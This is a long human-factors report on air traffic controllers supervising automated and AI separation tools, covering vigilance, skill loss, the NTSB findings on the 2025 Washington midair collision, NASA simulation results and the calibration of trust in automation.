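Some psychologists doubt that situational awareness explains anything. John Flach warned in 1995 that the reasoning can be circular: a controller misses a conflict because of lost awareness, and the evidence for the lost awareness is the missed conflict. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that such terms are folk models, which sound like explanations but fit almost any mishap and are hard to prove wrong. An investigator who writes that a controller "lost the picture" may not go on to ask what the display showed or who else was in the room.

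Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended the concept of situational awareness in 2008, arguing that it is distinct from performance and that researchers can measure it independently. They also considered it useful for diagnosis, since an overloaded controller needs different help from one whose display hides something important.

This is a good answer when researchers measure awareness before they know the outcome. If a low SAGAT score ten minutes into a simulation predicts a missed conflict at fifteen, the reasoning is not circular. The answer is weaker for accidents, because nobody tested the controller beforehand and investigators have to reconstruct what he or she knew.

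### Controlling and watching

In 2001, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman studied the very different roles people can have when looking at the same traffic. Planners were then considering Free Flight, a proposal to make pilots responsible for keeping their aircraft apart while controllers mostly watched.

According to a summary of the experiment, *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, controllers either controlled or only monitored the same simulated traffic, at moderate and high density. Passive monitoring and high density each worsened performance. Monitors had more time to study the traffic because they did not have to give clearances, but this did not make up for the loss of an active role.

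In the experiment, pilots took over separation, so the results apply only indirectly to an AI agent. Controllers might find an agent easier to follow than a dozen crews making their own choices if it solves similar conflicts in similar ways, or harder to follow if it picks solutions no controller would choose.

Some evidence suggests that people can supervise a machine well. The National Research Council describes a 1993 study by Parasuraman in which automation periodically took over part of a set of flight-related tasks. Participants did better on the tasks they kept and reported less workload, and tests after the session showed that they had supervised the automated task satisfactorily. They may have coped because they were never away from the task for long, which suggests that giving work back to the controller at intervals could help.

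### How supervision weakens the picture

Suppose an AI agent runs the sector and clears BAW123 to flight level 310. A controller doing the same job would have compared its track with another aircraft's, chosen the level, spoken the clearance and listened to the pilot read it back. A person supervising the agent may only see a number change on the aircraft's label.

Giving a clearance and hearing the pilot read it back draws a controller's attention to that aircraft and updates the controller's mental picture of it, according to studies cited in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). A controller who supervises a machine has far fewer of these exchanges. Jennifer Homendy chairs the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and her testimony to Congress reproduces the analysis from the board's report on a collision in Washington.

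Controllers also remember less when they do less themselves. The National Research Council gives the example of software that automatically updates the times at which aircraft will reach points along their routes. Updating these times by hand is dull and takes effort, but it helps controllers remember them. When the software does it, controllers can remember the times less well.

Poorer memory can delay the detection of a problem. A controller who has stopped BAW123 at 310 expects it to level off and will probably check at about the right moment. If the label then reads 313 and rising, the controller can tell that something is wrong. A supervisor has less reason to look just then, and on seeing 313 must first find out whether the agent has issued a new clearance. Even experts at work can be slow to notice the unexpected. Homendy cites a 2021 study in which tower controllers' average times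 to detect abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds.

A supervisor who takes over from automation must first rebuild a mental picture of the traffic. Cañas, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *Mental Workload in the Explanation of Automation Effects on ATC Performance*, describe ordinary control as a loop in which a person observes the traffic, acts, observes the result and corrects it if necessary. Automation takes the person out of this loop, so they may not notice when it fails, or may notice too late to take control.

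The supervisor may have little time to recover. Two aircraft 20 nautical miles apart and closing directly at 440 knots will be 5 miles apart in about two minutes. If the supervisor takes 30 seconds to notice the problem and another minute to understand it, about half a minute remains to choose a clearance, say it, hear the readback and wait for the aircraft to turn.

Intervening early can also cause problems. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, explored a future system in which aircraft have more freedom and the controller manages only the exceptions. They briefed working controllers, pilots and dispatchers on the system's rules and studied how these participants dealt with problems in it. A controller in such a system who intervenes early has little evidence that anything is wrong and may spoil a good plan, but one who waits for clear evidence may have too little time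 to fix the problem.

### When too little work becomes too much

Cañas and colleagues worked on AUTOPACE, a European project on the effects of high automation on controllers. They define mental workload as a ratio:

workload = mental resources demanded / mental resources available

Automation reduces the demand on controllers, which should lower their workload. But AUTOPACE assumes that automation also affects the resources they have available to meet that demand. If controllers with little to do become less alert, both demand and resources shrink, so workload, the ratio of the two, may fall less than expected.

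Some invented numbers show why this could be dangerous. A controller has 100 units of attention available and a task that demands 60, so the workload is 0.6. An agent takes over much of the task and demand falls to 30, but the controller's available attention drifts down to 50. The workload is still 0.6, and nothing seems wrong. Then the agent fails, and demand jumps to 70. A controller who had been doing the work would be at 0.7, but one who had been supervising the agent is at 1.4 until their attention recovers.

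Cañas and colleagues also warn that a failure may cause a surge of stress that could lead to panic and erratic behaviour. They explored their hypotheses with a computer model of a controller, which makes the mechanism plausible but does not show how large the effect would be in a real operations room.

### Vigilance in quiet traffic

Machines are likely to take over quiet traffic first, as ARGOS would at night. The controller's main task would then be to stay vigilant for rare events that come without warning.

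People are not good at monitoring for long periods. In laboratory studies, they detect fewer events and react more slowly as the session goes on. The National Research Council reports that most of the decline happens within 30 minutes, and that it can begin within five minutes when targets are very hard to see.

Modern radar displays make aircraft easy to see, so a controller is more likely to miss what is unusual about an aircraft than the aircraft itself. Reluctance to act can add to the problem. Over a long watch, people generally become more cautious about deciding that something is wrong. In a 1981 study of conflict detection, experienced controllers were more willing than trainees to call for a correction, perhaps because the trainees were less sure of their judgement. Training can change how readily people judge that something is wrong, and it can reduce but not eliminate the decline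 in detection.

Watching may be boring, but people also report that it involves a mental workload similar to that of solving problems or making decisions. Counting aircraft would not measure this workload, since the task load in a nearly empty sector is close to zero. A provider that moved controllers from active work to supervision because it seemed restful could leave them more tired than before.

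Older error records suggest that light traffic does not guarantee safety. In a 1990 study of 217 incidents, the Canadian Aviation Safety Board attributed 60% of the system errors to lapses in controllers' planning, judgement or attention. Most of the operational errors happened when traffic complexity was low, and American data showed a similar pattern.

Controllers may make most of their errors in quiet traffic only because they spend more hours in it, so these figures do not prove that an hour of quiet traffic is riskier than an hour of heavy traffic. Endsley and a colleague found in 1996 that errors seemed to increase with workload, at least when workload was high. The National Research Council reasonably concluded that very low and very high workload can both impair performance, but the records do not show where between them the risk is lowest.

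The systematic review *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* lists ways that controllers' attention fails, including reduced alertness in low traffic and slower responses when automation handles routine tasks. A controller supervising an AI agent at three in the morning would face both problems, and probably fatigue too.

Shorter watches might help. Under the agreement between the FAA and its controllers, controllers should not have to work more than two hours in a row without a break. In the laboratory, most of the vigilance decline appears within half an hour. The two-hour limit may suit active control well enough, because that work is more varied than a laboratory watch, but the limit would need fresh testing for people who mainly supervise.

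### Keeping the skill to take over

A controller can lose awareness of the traffic in minutes. The skill to control traffic takes longer to lose, but a break or a careful look at the display will not restore it. In the United Kingdom, controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to keep a validation, which qualifies them to work a particular sector.

That is a little over three hours a week. The rule counts time, which is a sensible measure of practice as long as the controller makes the decisions. If an agent made most of them, a controller might spend 14 hours at the position and issue only a few clearances. A provider would have to decide whether supervising counts towards the total, or set aside hours in which controllers work without the agent. It would presumably want some of those hours to be busy, since practice in light traffic may not prepare controllers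 for the agent failing at peak traffic.

Practice matters partly because it makes actions automatic, which frees memory for other things, as Homendy notes when arguing for more scenario-based training. A controller who has not turned aircraft off their routes for weeks may have to think about which heading to give just when the agent has failed and the rest of the traffic needs attention. Simulator sessions could provide some of the missing practice, including in taking over from a failed agent, which controllers would rarely do on ordinary shifts.

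Nobody yet knows how quickly controllers would lose their skills while supervising an agent, because none has spent months doing so with live traffic. Experiments on taking back control often use novices, such as the 204 undergraduates in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. Because students have no long-practised skill to lose, these experiments can show how people regain their awareness of the traffic after taking back a sector from a machine, but not how quickly a controller's skills would fade.

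### Awareness shared across the room

Controllers also rely on one another, often without anyone asking for help. They watch how busy their colleagues are and adapt. A controller who sees that a colleague in the next sector is struggling might wait before asking for a different level, or resolve a conflict early so that it does not cross the boundary. A planner who hears the radio can notice a wrong readback.

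An agent would need some other way to know that the controller in the next sector was overloaded, such as a forecast of clearances or a button for the controller to press. Human controllers would also lose information about the agent's sector. They can hear strain in a colleague's voice, but an agent's behavior may not change until it reaches a situation it cannot handle.

Adding people does not always improve shared awareness of the traffic, because they have to coordinate with each other. After an accident at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, some tower controllers there said they felt that having one person control both aeroplanes and helicopters gave better awareness and less work, as there was no second controller to coordinate with. But controllers also saw benefits in separate positions, including another person watching the traffic and a less crowded radio frequency.

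### The collision near Washington National Airport

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near the airport, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) puts the main blame on the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach, and on the system's overreliance on pilots to avoid other aircraft by sight. It also names as a cause the tower team's loss of situational awareness under the high workload of two combined positions.

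A single controller was working both the aeroplane and helicopter positions. The tower was below its staffing target, but the NTSB found that it had enough people for the supervisor to have separated the positions. Investigators could not establish why someone had combined them earlier that day, because the tower had stopped requiring a written reason in June 2024.

In the 20 minutes before the collision, the controller was handling between 7 and 12 aircraft. He told investigators that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, when traffic peaked at ten aircraft. He considered asking for the positions to be split, but a helicopter left and the traffic seemed manageable again.

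Traffic then rose to 12 aircraft about 90 seconds before the collision. Homendy reports that the controller and the aircraft exchanged 29 radio transmissions in the last two minutes, or about one every four seconds. The controller communicated with six of the aircraft during that time and had to keep track of the other six as well. Radio exchanges may strengthen a controller's awareness of one aircraft, but here they also took attention from the rest.

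The helicopter crew had said they could see the jet and would keep clear of it, and the controller had approved this. The NTSB thinks he therefore did not expect a conflict, and notes that such expectations make problems harder to notice, especially under high workload. A controller supervising a usually reliable agent could likewise not expect errors, and so find them harder to notice.

The NTSB concluded that combining the positions had increased the controller's workload and harmed his awareness, and that the amount and complexity of traffic called for separate positions. With separate positions, he would have handled seven aeroplanes and another controller would have handled the five helicopters. The NTSB found only that the helicopter crew "might" then have received a more timely and effective warning about the jet, not that the accident would have been prevented.

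Two colleagues were in a position to help. The assistant controller heard the conflict alert while writing down what the helicopters were doing, a task the NTSB thought she should have left until traffic had eased. The supervisor had been in that role for more than two hours, with no rule entitling him to a break, and was probably less alert as a result. He later said the positions had not needed splitting during the previous hour because there was only one helicopter at a time, but there had been five at both busy points.

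The supervisor's statement is better evidence of lost awareness than the collision, because his account of the traffic would have been wrong even if the aircraft had missed each other. It is weaker evidence than a test during the shift would have been, because he gave it after witnessing the accident, which may have affected his memory.

The conflict alert went off while the controller was speaking to another helicopter, and about six seconds passed before he asked the army crew whether they had the jet in sight. By then, the collision was about 20 seconds away. He told the crew to pass behind the jet, but did not give either crew a standard safety alert with the other aircraft's position and an instruction to turn, climb or descend. The NTSB found that such an alert could have allowed either crew to avoid the collision. Homendy notes that it would also have taken the controller more mental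 effort than a short question.

Alerts were common at the tower and often concerned aircraft that were not in conflict. An alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the previous half hour, although several of these were probably the same alert continuing. The software uses three calculations to detect a conflict, but the alert is the same whichever one triggers it, so the controller has to work out how serious the situation is. The NTSB cites research estimating that 81 to 87% of alerts are a nuisance. It recommended that the FAA make alerts reflect the severity of the conflict and train controllers to use them.

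## Does the human limit set the pace of AI-assisted control?

The experimental agent Mallard repeats its planning for a whole sector every few seconds, while a controller may spend most of a minute on one conflict. It is tempting to conclude that traffic could grow as fast as the software improves. The argument against this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The controller answers for separation in the sector.
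2. Answering for it requires judging each clearance that a machine proposes.
3. Judging a clearance takes time and an up-to-date picture of the traffic.
4. A controller's time is limited, and so is the amount of traffic he or she can keep in the picture.
5. Traffic therefore cannot safely outgrow the controller's judgement, however fast the machine is.

Hardly anyone disputes that controllers' time and attention are limited, but people disagree about how long it takes to judge a proposal and whether the controller has to judge every one.

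People can be responsible for a system without checking everything it produces. Controllers rely on radar positions, and nobody expects them to verify each one, presumably because long experience has shown that the equipment is seldom wrong. Whether they must judge each clearance the AI produces therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that the AI is reliable. Without that evidence, a controller who stops checking is still responsible for decisions that no person has judged.

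### When advice saves time

Suppose a controller needs s seconds to solve a conflict alone. With an advisory, the controller spends c seconds checking the proposal, rejects a fraction r of proposals, and solves those conflicts afresh. The average time per conflict is then c + rs. Advice saves time only if this is less than s, which means

c < (1 − r)s

Suppose s is 40 seconds and r is 0.25. These numbers are invented, but the solving time is realistic, since Welch and colleagues allowed 50 seconds for all the work on a conflict. With these values, checking has to take less than 30 seconds. The table assumes that checking takes 15 seconds and adds the time to read an explanation of the proposal.

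| Checking | Reading the explanation | Solving rejected cases afresh (average) | Total | Saved, compared with 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 0 s | 10 s | 25 s | 15 s |
| 15 s | 10 s | 10 s | 35 s | 5 s |
| 15 s | 15 s | 10 s | 40 s | 0 s |
| 15 s | 20 s | 10 s | 45 s | −5 s |

An explanation could save as much time as it takes if it led controllers to reject fewer proposals. To save that much, a 10-second explanation would have to lower the rejected fraction by 10/40, or 0.25, which in this example means controllers would have to reject nothing. Any benefit from such an explanation would have to come from better decisions, such as catching a bad proposal, rather than from speed.

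Times also vary widely around the average. A conflict takes 15 seconds when the controller accepts a proposal without reading an explanation, but 55 seconds when the controller rejects it, which is longer than it would have taken without the tool. Those slow cases may well be the hardest conflicts, with the least time to spare. If controllers rejected 60% of proposals in complicated traffic, the tool would save time only if checking a proposal took less than 16 seconds. However, a controller who has examined a rejected proposal has already looked at the aircraft involved and may solve the conflict faster.

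In the capacity equation discussed earlier, saving 15 of the 50 seconds per conflict would raise the limit from 16 aircraft to about 18.

### Is checking quicker than solving?

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. A controller working alone on BAW123 and AEU666 has to consider levels and headings for both aircraft. If a machine proposes stopping BAW123 at flight level 310, the controller only has to check whether that level is free and whether BAW123 can still reach its exit level in time.

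But to check whether 310 is free, a controller has to look at every aircraft that might use it, which is much of the work of solving the conflict. A controller with a current picture of the traffic may know at once, but otherwise has to search. Controllers who do less of the work themselves tend to have a poorer picture, so checking could become slower the more they rely on advice.

The best evidence comes from a series of simulations at NASA's Ames Research Center. They used software devised by Heinz Erzberger, which lists manoeuvres in order of preference, calculates a flyable path for the first, and tests it for new conflicts. If the path fails, the software tries the next manoeuvre. *Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels* (Homola, 2008) reports the 2007 trial, which compared people working without this algorithm, people using it for advice, and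 the algorithm working alone. Nine people took part, including retired controllers, and the test airspace held about 30, 60 or 90 aircraft at a time. The table gives the average number of losses of separation in each run.

| Traffic | People without the algorithm | People with its advice | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Twice normal | 1.81 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Three times normal | 28.19 | 4.13 | 3.50 |

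At three times normal traffic, the advice also cut the average workload rating from 5.1 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale. But the participants may not have been judging the proposals they accepted. At that traffic level they attempted about 109 resolutions in half an hour, or about one every 16 seconds, and used the algorithm for 96% of them. They modified only 2.9% of its proposals, compared with 9.2% in normal traffic, even though their average rating of how acceptable the advice was fell from 6.6 to 5.7 out of 7.

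Homola suggests that participants may have accepted the advice because they needed to save time. If so, the low rate of changes does not show that they checked the advice quickly, because they may hardly have checked it at all. The comparison with the algorithm working alone fits this reading. People using the advice had fewer losses of separation than the algorithm alone at twice normal traffic, perhaps because they had time to improve on it, but slightly more at three times normal traffic.

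This comparison is weak evidence, though. The algorithm ran once on each of two scenarios per traffic level, and it acted only within eight minutes of a loss of separation, while participants could act twelve minutes ahead.

The trial was also much easier than a controller's real job. The participants' only task was to resolve conflicts, and they knew the software would detect every one. They had no aircraft to hand over and sent their clearances by data link. In normal traffic, they rated their workload barely above the minimum of 1, whereas participants in an earlier simulation with more of the usual tasks gave ratings of nearly 4. The number of aircraft they managed is therefore weak evidence of how many a controller could handle with the same tool in an operations room.

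### Checking only some clearances

Controllers could make fewer judgements, and so have more time for each, by checking only a sample of the machine's clearances. But a controller who checks one clearance in ten will, on average, catch at most one bad clearance in ten. Sampling can show how good the clearances are in general, but it cannot protect aircraft whose clearances nobody checked.

NASA tried a more selective arrangement, in which software detected the conflicts, sent most clearances directly to the aircraft, and passed exceptions to the controller. *A Controller-in-the-Loop Simulation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance* (Homola, Prevot and colleagues, 2010) describes responsibility for separation as resting with the service provider, meaning the controller and the software together. This arrangement changes both premises of the argument, because the controller no longer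 answers for separation alone and does not judge every clearance.

In the simulation, the software referred a conflict to the controller if resolving it would take a turn of more than 31 degrees or a change of level of more than 2,200 feet. A separate program handled urgent conflicts. When two aircraft were less than two minutes from losing separation, it sent one or both of them a new heading without the controller's approval, and the controller then had to put them back on their routes. Current FAA managers, all qualified on radar, worked the traffic together with recently retired controllers.

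| Without arrival schedules | 1.5 times normal traffic | Twice normal traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts per run | 69 | 113 |
| Controllers' share of non-urgent resolutions | 14% | 21% |
| Urgent program's share of all resolutions | 12% | 22% |
| Average workload, from 1 to 6 | 1.78 | 2.01 |

Traffic grew by about a third, but conflicts grew by nearly two thirds, and the software referred a larger share of them to controllers. If total resolutions rose in proportion to conflicts, controllers had about twice as many to handle. Referring only the exceptions lets a controller supervise more traffic, but the exceptions increase faster than the traffic, so controllers eventually reach their limit again.

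Safety worsened more than one would expect from workload. Including runs with arrival schedules, there were two operational errors at the lower traffic level and twelve at the higher one. An operational error meant that two aircraft came within 4.5 nautical miles and 800 feet of each other. Participants rated the operation safe 91% of the time at the lower level and 68% at the higher.

The number of aircraft in a sector did not explain these errors well. A small sector with climbing and descending traffic had the third-highest count of the four sectors but accounted for 55% of the urgent resolutions and about half of the operational errors. The sector with the second-highest count had no operational errors.

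Another part of the 2010 simulation tested the same arrangement under more demanding conditions. Prevot, Mercer and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of High Density Air Traffic Operations with Automation for Separation Assurance*, describe four three-hour runs across eight sectors, with storms to avoid and arrival times to meet. One sector held as many as 62 aircraft at once, in airspace where the FAA's alert value is at most 18. The scenarios would have produced 1,450 losses of separation if nobody had acted, and 42 occurred.

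The controllers and the software prevented 97% of the losses of separation at traffic levels far beyond what controllers handle today. The remaining 42 still came to about one for every two and a quarter hours of running a sector, a rate no provider would accept.

In 64% of the losses of separation, the software detected the conflict at the last minute or not at all. Prevot and colleagues attributed only 12% to controller errors, and another 12% to controllers and software trying to resolve the same conflict in different ways. Some losses had more than one cause. Because the software was usually at fault, these results could be taken to mean that the human limit no longer mattered.

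However, nobody was well placed to catch the software's mistakes. The display hid the full labels of most aircraft so that controllers could attend to the exceptions, and conflicts the software missed were not among those exceptions. Controllers working 50 aircraft this way cannot also search the rest for missed conflicts. How far traffic can exceed what controllers could check themselves therefore depends on how reliable the detection software is. Prevot and colleagues expected better technology and procedures to eliminate most of the losses, but the 2010 runs could not show whether they would.

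The three-hour runs were long enough to show some effects of time. Twenty of the 42 losses came in the last hour. About 31% came in the first ten or last three minutes of a controller's one-hour turn, which make up 22% of the hour. The difference is only about four losses, so it may be chance, but a controller who has just taken charge of 40 aircraft could easily have a weaker picture of them.

### Leaving the simple traffic to the machine

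The ARGOS project at the Maastricht centre (MUAC) proposes to divide traffic, rather than decisions, between controllers and automation. MUAC's slides describe fully automated separation for "basic" traffic and decision support for complex traffic. The idea began with the wish for a system that could control traffic between one and three in the morning.

Automating night operations would not raise the number of aircraft each controller could handle at busy times, because sectors would still depend on their controllers during the day. It might still be worth doing, because a centre that needed fewer controllers at night could roster more by day and open more sectors.

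Dividing the aircraft within a busy sector might raise the limit, but it is hard to decide which aircraft are simple. MUAC lists a study of this question among its activities. For example, BAW123 is simple on its own, but once AEU666 crosses its path, neither aircraft is simple, even though BAW123 itself hasn't changed.

Twenty aircraft make 190 pairs that must be kept apart. If the machine takes ten of the aircraft, 45 pairs contain only its aircraft, 45 contain only the controller's, and 100 contain one of each. If the controller has to keep those mixed pairs apart, the machine takes over less than a quarter of the pairs. If the machine has to steer around the controller's aircraft, it takes over about three quarters, but it then needs the controller's plans for those aircraft.

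Some pairs of aircraft are more likely to conflict than others, so these proportions only illustrate the problem. Assigning aircraft to the machine by route or level could keep the two groups mostly apart.

NASA's results offer some support for giving level traffic to the machine. Both aircraft were cruising level in only nine of the 42 losses of separation, while in the others at least one was climbing or descending. But calculating how much safer the level traffic was would require knowing how many conflicts of each kind arose. Participants also tended to prefer handling climbs and descents themselves. Of the 17 times they named tasks they would rather do themselves, 13 included approving climbs and descents.

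A controller left with only the difficult aircraft may not be able to handle many more. Replacing eight cruising aircraft with eight climbing through crossing traffic adds work without changing the count.

In *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, Hendrickx uses a comparison with autonomous cars to distinguish tools that speed up human decisions from systems that make decisions while operators monitor them. He says the monitored systems were developed without enough regard for what operators need. Handing basic traffic over to automation completely might avoid some of these problems, provided controllers aren't expected to keep monitoring it.

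ARGOS has not yet been shown to work in a live sector. In May 2026, EUROCONTROL (2026) was seeking a programmer for the system's human-machine interface, and the contract notice dated July still referred to a prototype. There seem to be no public trial results showing how much traffic it could take from a controller.

### Removing peaks before they arrive

Flow tools, such as the SMART software that advises American traffic managers, act before aircraft reach the sector. Suppose a sector holds 6 aircraft half the time and 16 the other half, for an average of 11. If traffic managers could keep it at a steady 14, it would handle 27% more traffic with a lower peak.

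Smoothing the traffic in this way lets the sector run closer to the controller's limit but does not raise that limit. It also removes the quiet spells in which a controller can catch up. A controller who can handle 16 aircraft for five minutes might not manage 14 for an hour, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

Schedules can also create work for the controller. In half of the 30-minute runs by Homola and colleagues, controllers had to deliver some aircraft at set times, with software to help them. These runs had fewer conflicts, 58 instead of 69 at the lower traffic level and 102 instead of 113 at the higher. But the controllers' share of the non-urgent resolutions rose from 14% to 20% at the lower level and from 21% to 25% at the higher, so the number they handled probably changed little. The number of operational errors was the same with and without schedules.

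The three-hour runs showed a larger increase in workload. Controllers rated their mental workload at an average of 4.6 out of 7 with heavy schedules, when they often had to delay arrivals by more than five minutes, compared with 3.4 with light schedules. The heavy-schedule runs also contained more aircraft, so the schedules may not explain the whole difference. Delaying an aircraft before take-off would spare the en-route controller most of this work, so it is the more promising use of flow tools.

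### If the machine stops

Another argument for a human limit applies even if the machine controls traffic well and nobody needs to check its clearances. The machine may fail, or controllers may have to switch it off. People must then keep the aircraft apart, so there must never be more traffic than they can safely take over.

A controller who suddenly had to take over 62 aircraft could not realistically handle them all, since Lee and colleagues found traffic unmanageable when a sector averaged 19 to 23 aircraft.

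The 2007 trial gives some idea of what would happen if a controller had to take over from a failed agent. At three times normal traffic, participants without the algorithm had 28 losses of separation per run, or nearly one a minute, and they abandoned four of these runs. They still had perfect conflict detection and had been in charge from the start. A controller taking over would first have to rebuild a picture of the traffic, and might not have conflict detection.

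One reply to this argument is redundancy, in which another system takes over when the main one fails. Airports International reports that Maastricht chose Frequentis to supply controller positions for its fallback system. These positions will mirror the main ones and connect to separate flight-data software, which is meant to keep capacity high during a failure. This duplication protects controllers against broken equipment, but it would not help much against a design error in an agent, because two copies of the same agent would make the same mistake.

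A backup gives better protection if it runs different software, but a backup that acts late has fewer options, and its solutions can disturb aircraft that were previously safe. NASA's urgent program was a backup that ran different software. In the three-hour runs, 24% of the losses involved new conflicts that arose after its manoeuvres had taken aircraft off their planned routes.

Another approach is gradual degradation, in which the system loses one function at a time and the provider reduces traffic at each step. If a machine stopped proposing clearances but still detected conflicts, the controller would be in a similar position to the 2007 participants who worked without the algorithm. They had about two losses of separation per run at twice normal traffic, compared with 28 at three times. Both rates are unacceptable, but a controller starting from twice normal traffic would have much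 less to recover from.

Gradual degradation works only if there is some warning of the problem. Recovery also takes time, even after the cause has gone. In the three-hour runs, controllers' workload remained high after the storms had cleared. A provider that restored full traffic as soon as the software was working again could overload controllers who were still dealing with the effects of the failure.

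### How much time a buffer buys

Kent and colleagues test each of Mallard's plans against a 15-minute loss of communication. This would also help if the agent stopped, because the last clearances would in principle keep the aircraft apart while controllers worked out what was happening and neighbouring sectors stopped sending more traffic.

For example, suppose a controller can handle 16 aircraft, and the agent fails while it is controlling 32. The aircraft are evenly spaced, and each takes 20 minutes to cross the sector. Neighbouring sectors need five minutes to stop the inflow, and until then the count stays at 32 because new aircraft replace those leaving. Over the next ten minutes, half the aircraft leave and none enter. When the 15-minute buffer ends, 16 remain, which the controller can handle.

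For a buffer of B minutes, a delay of d minutes before the inflow stops, a crossing time of T minutes and a human limit of M aircraft, the most traffic the sector could safely hold is

N = M / (1 − (B − d)/T)

The formula applies when B − d is between zero and T. With the values above, N is 16/0.5, or 32. If stopping the inflow took 15 minutes, the buffer would not help and N would be 16.

Traffic therefore does not have to be limited to what a controller could handle immediately after the automation fails. If the buffer holds, the controller only has to be able to handle the traffic that remains when it runs out. But the more aircraft there are, the harder it is to find clearances that keep them all apart for 15 minutes, and the detours needed to do so might cancel part of the benefit of automation.

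The calculation also assumes that neighbouring sectors can help. They would have to accept aircraft leaving the affected sector at unplanned levels and delay others due to enter it. If they used the same agent, they might lose it at the same time. The early tests of Mallard in simplified traffic do not show how a group of sectors would cope with such a failure.

### Which limit applies where

The two arguments have different force depending on what the machine does.

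| Arrangement | Does the controller judge each clearance? | Main limit in normal operation | Position if the machine stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on each conflict | Yes, if there is time to check properly | The controller's time and picture of the traffic | The controller is already in charge, but traffic may exceed what he or she can handle without advice |
| Machine acts and refers exceptions | Only the exceptions | The number of exceptions, and conflicts the software misses | Traffic may be far above the human limit |
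| Machine handles simple flights | Only for the controller's own flights | Those flights, and conflicts between them and the machine's | The controller inherits flights that he or she has not been following |
| Machine runs a quiet sector at night | No | The machine's reliability | The count may be manageable, if a controller is ready to take over |

The argument that the human limit sets the pace is strongest for advisories, because the controller remains responsible and a clearance takes effect only after a human decision. Once checking takes up most of the time, faster software helps little. A provider can avoid this limit by letting controllers accept advice they have not judged, as may have happened in NASA's heaviest traffic. But the system is then automated in practice, and the provider has not shown that the automation is safe enough to work alone.

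When the machine acts by itself, controllers' capacity to check its decisions matters less, and their ability to take over if it fails matters more. A provider could justify more traffic than a controller can handle unaided only by showing how it would reduce the number of aircraft before the buffer after a failure ran out. At night, traffic may already be light enough, but the controller on duty would still need time to find out where the aircraft are and what the machine had planned for them.

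## What it means to trust a tool, and how trust goes wrong

The time a controller spends checking a machine's proposal depends only partly on how much he or she trusts the machine. In the heaviest traffic of NASA's 2007 trial, participants changed a smaller share of the software's proposals than in normal traffic, even though they rated its advice as less acceptable. An observer who saw only their actions might have concluded that they trusted the software more.

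### Five things that go by one name

People use "trust" to mean at least five things that can vary separately. The table shows each one for a tool that proposes stopping BAW123 at flight level 310.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | How well the tool does its job in the conditions at hand | Its proposals for climbing aircraft are usually sound |
| Trust | The controller's attitude towards the tool | The controller expects level 310 to be free |
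| Reliance | What the controller does with the tool | The controller issues the clearance after a glance at the traffic |
| Acceptance | Willingness to have the tool as part of the job | The controller would like to have it on every shift |
| Compliance | Responding when an alert goes off | The controller looks at BAW123 as soon as its label flashes |

A controller may trust a tool but not rely on it, for example because speaking the clearance is quicker than waiting for the tool's proposal. Controllers may also rely on a tool they don't trust because they have no time to do anything else. The word "accept" is also confusing, because it can refer to a single proposal or to the tool as a whole. A controller who accepts one proposal has relied on the tool once, but may still want it removed from the operations room.

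Controllers may comply with an alert because a rule requires it, even if they don't trust such alerts in general. FAA procedures, for example, require them to evaluate the reason for a conflict alert without delay.

A controller may also stop searching for conflicts when an alerting system is silent. False alarms give people reason to respond less to alerts, while missed conflicts give them reason to rely less on the system's silence. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that student pilots complied less with airborne conflict alerts as false alerts became more common.

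### What trust rests on

The distinction between trust and reliance follows Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review. It defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine acting on one's behalf will help achieve one's goals when the situation is uncertain and one is vulnerable. Trust therefore applies only when the outcome is uncertain and something depends on it.

In Lee and See's account, a controller forms beliefs about a tool from experience and from what colleagues say. These beliefs produce trust, which produces an intention to use the tool, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow.

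Roger Mayer and colleagues, in an influential 1995 paper, defined trust differently, as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which makes it an intention. Lee and See object that intentions and actions also depend on workload, situational awareness and self-confidence. Treating intentions or actions as trust would hide the cause when controllers leave a good tool unused because they are sure of their own solution, or follow a poor one because they are overloaded.

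In Lee and See's account, three kinds of information support trust in a tool:

- Performance is what the tool does, including how reliably it has solved problems like the present one.
- Process is how it works. A controller who knows that conflict software depends on recorded clearances will be wary of its output when one is missing.
- Purpose is what its designers built it to do, and whether the controller is using it for that.

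The FAA's two conflict tools show why a tool's purpose matters. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes Conflict Alert as a short-term alert and Conflict Probe as a tool that can detect conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. A controller who expected Conflict Alert to help with planning would think it a poor tool, even if it worked well as a last warning.

Trust based on only one kind of information tends to be fragile. Suppose a tool proposes a level that BAW123 cannot reach in time. A controller who knows only the tool's record cannot tell whether this is a one-off error or the start of a pattern, and may stop using the tool. A controller who knows that the software assumes a typical weight, and that BAW123 is unusually heavy, can be careful with heavy aircraft and keep using the tool for the rest.

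People also differ in how they adjust their trust, and Lee and See report that some people's trust closely follows changes in a machine's capability while other people's hardly changes. In a 1993 experiment with automation of constant reliability, people who had scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who had scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that people inclined to trust may also be better at adjusting their trust. Either way, a provider could not safely choose supervisors for a machine by picking the people who distrust machines most.

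### Right on average and wrong every time

Lee and See judge trust by how well it matches what the tool can do, which they call calibration. A person who overtrusts a tool expects more than it can deliver, and one who distrusts it expects less.

They add two measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how far trust changes when the tool's capability changes. Specificity is whether trust applies to particular functions of the tool and particular moments, or only to the tool as a whole.

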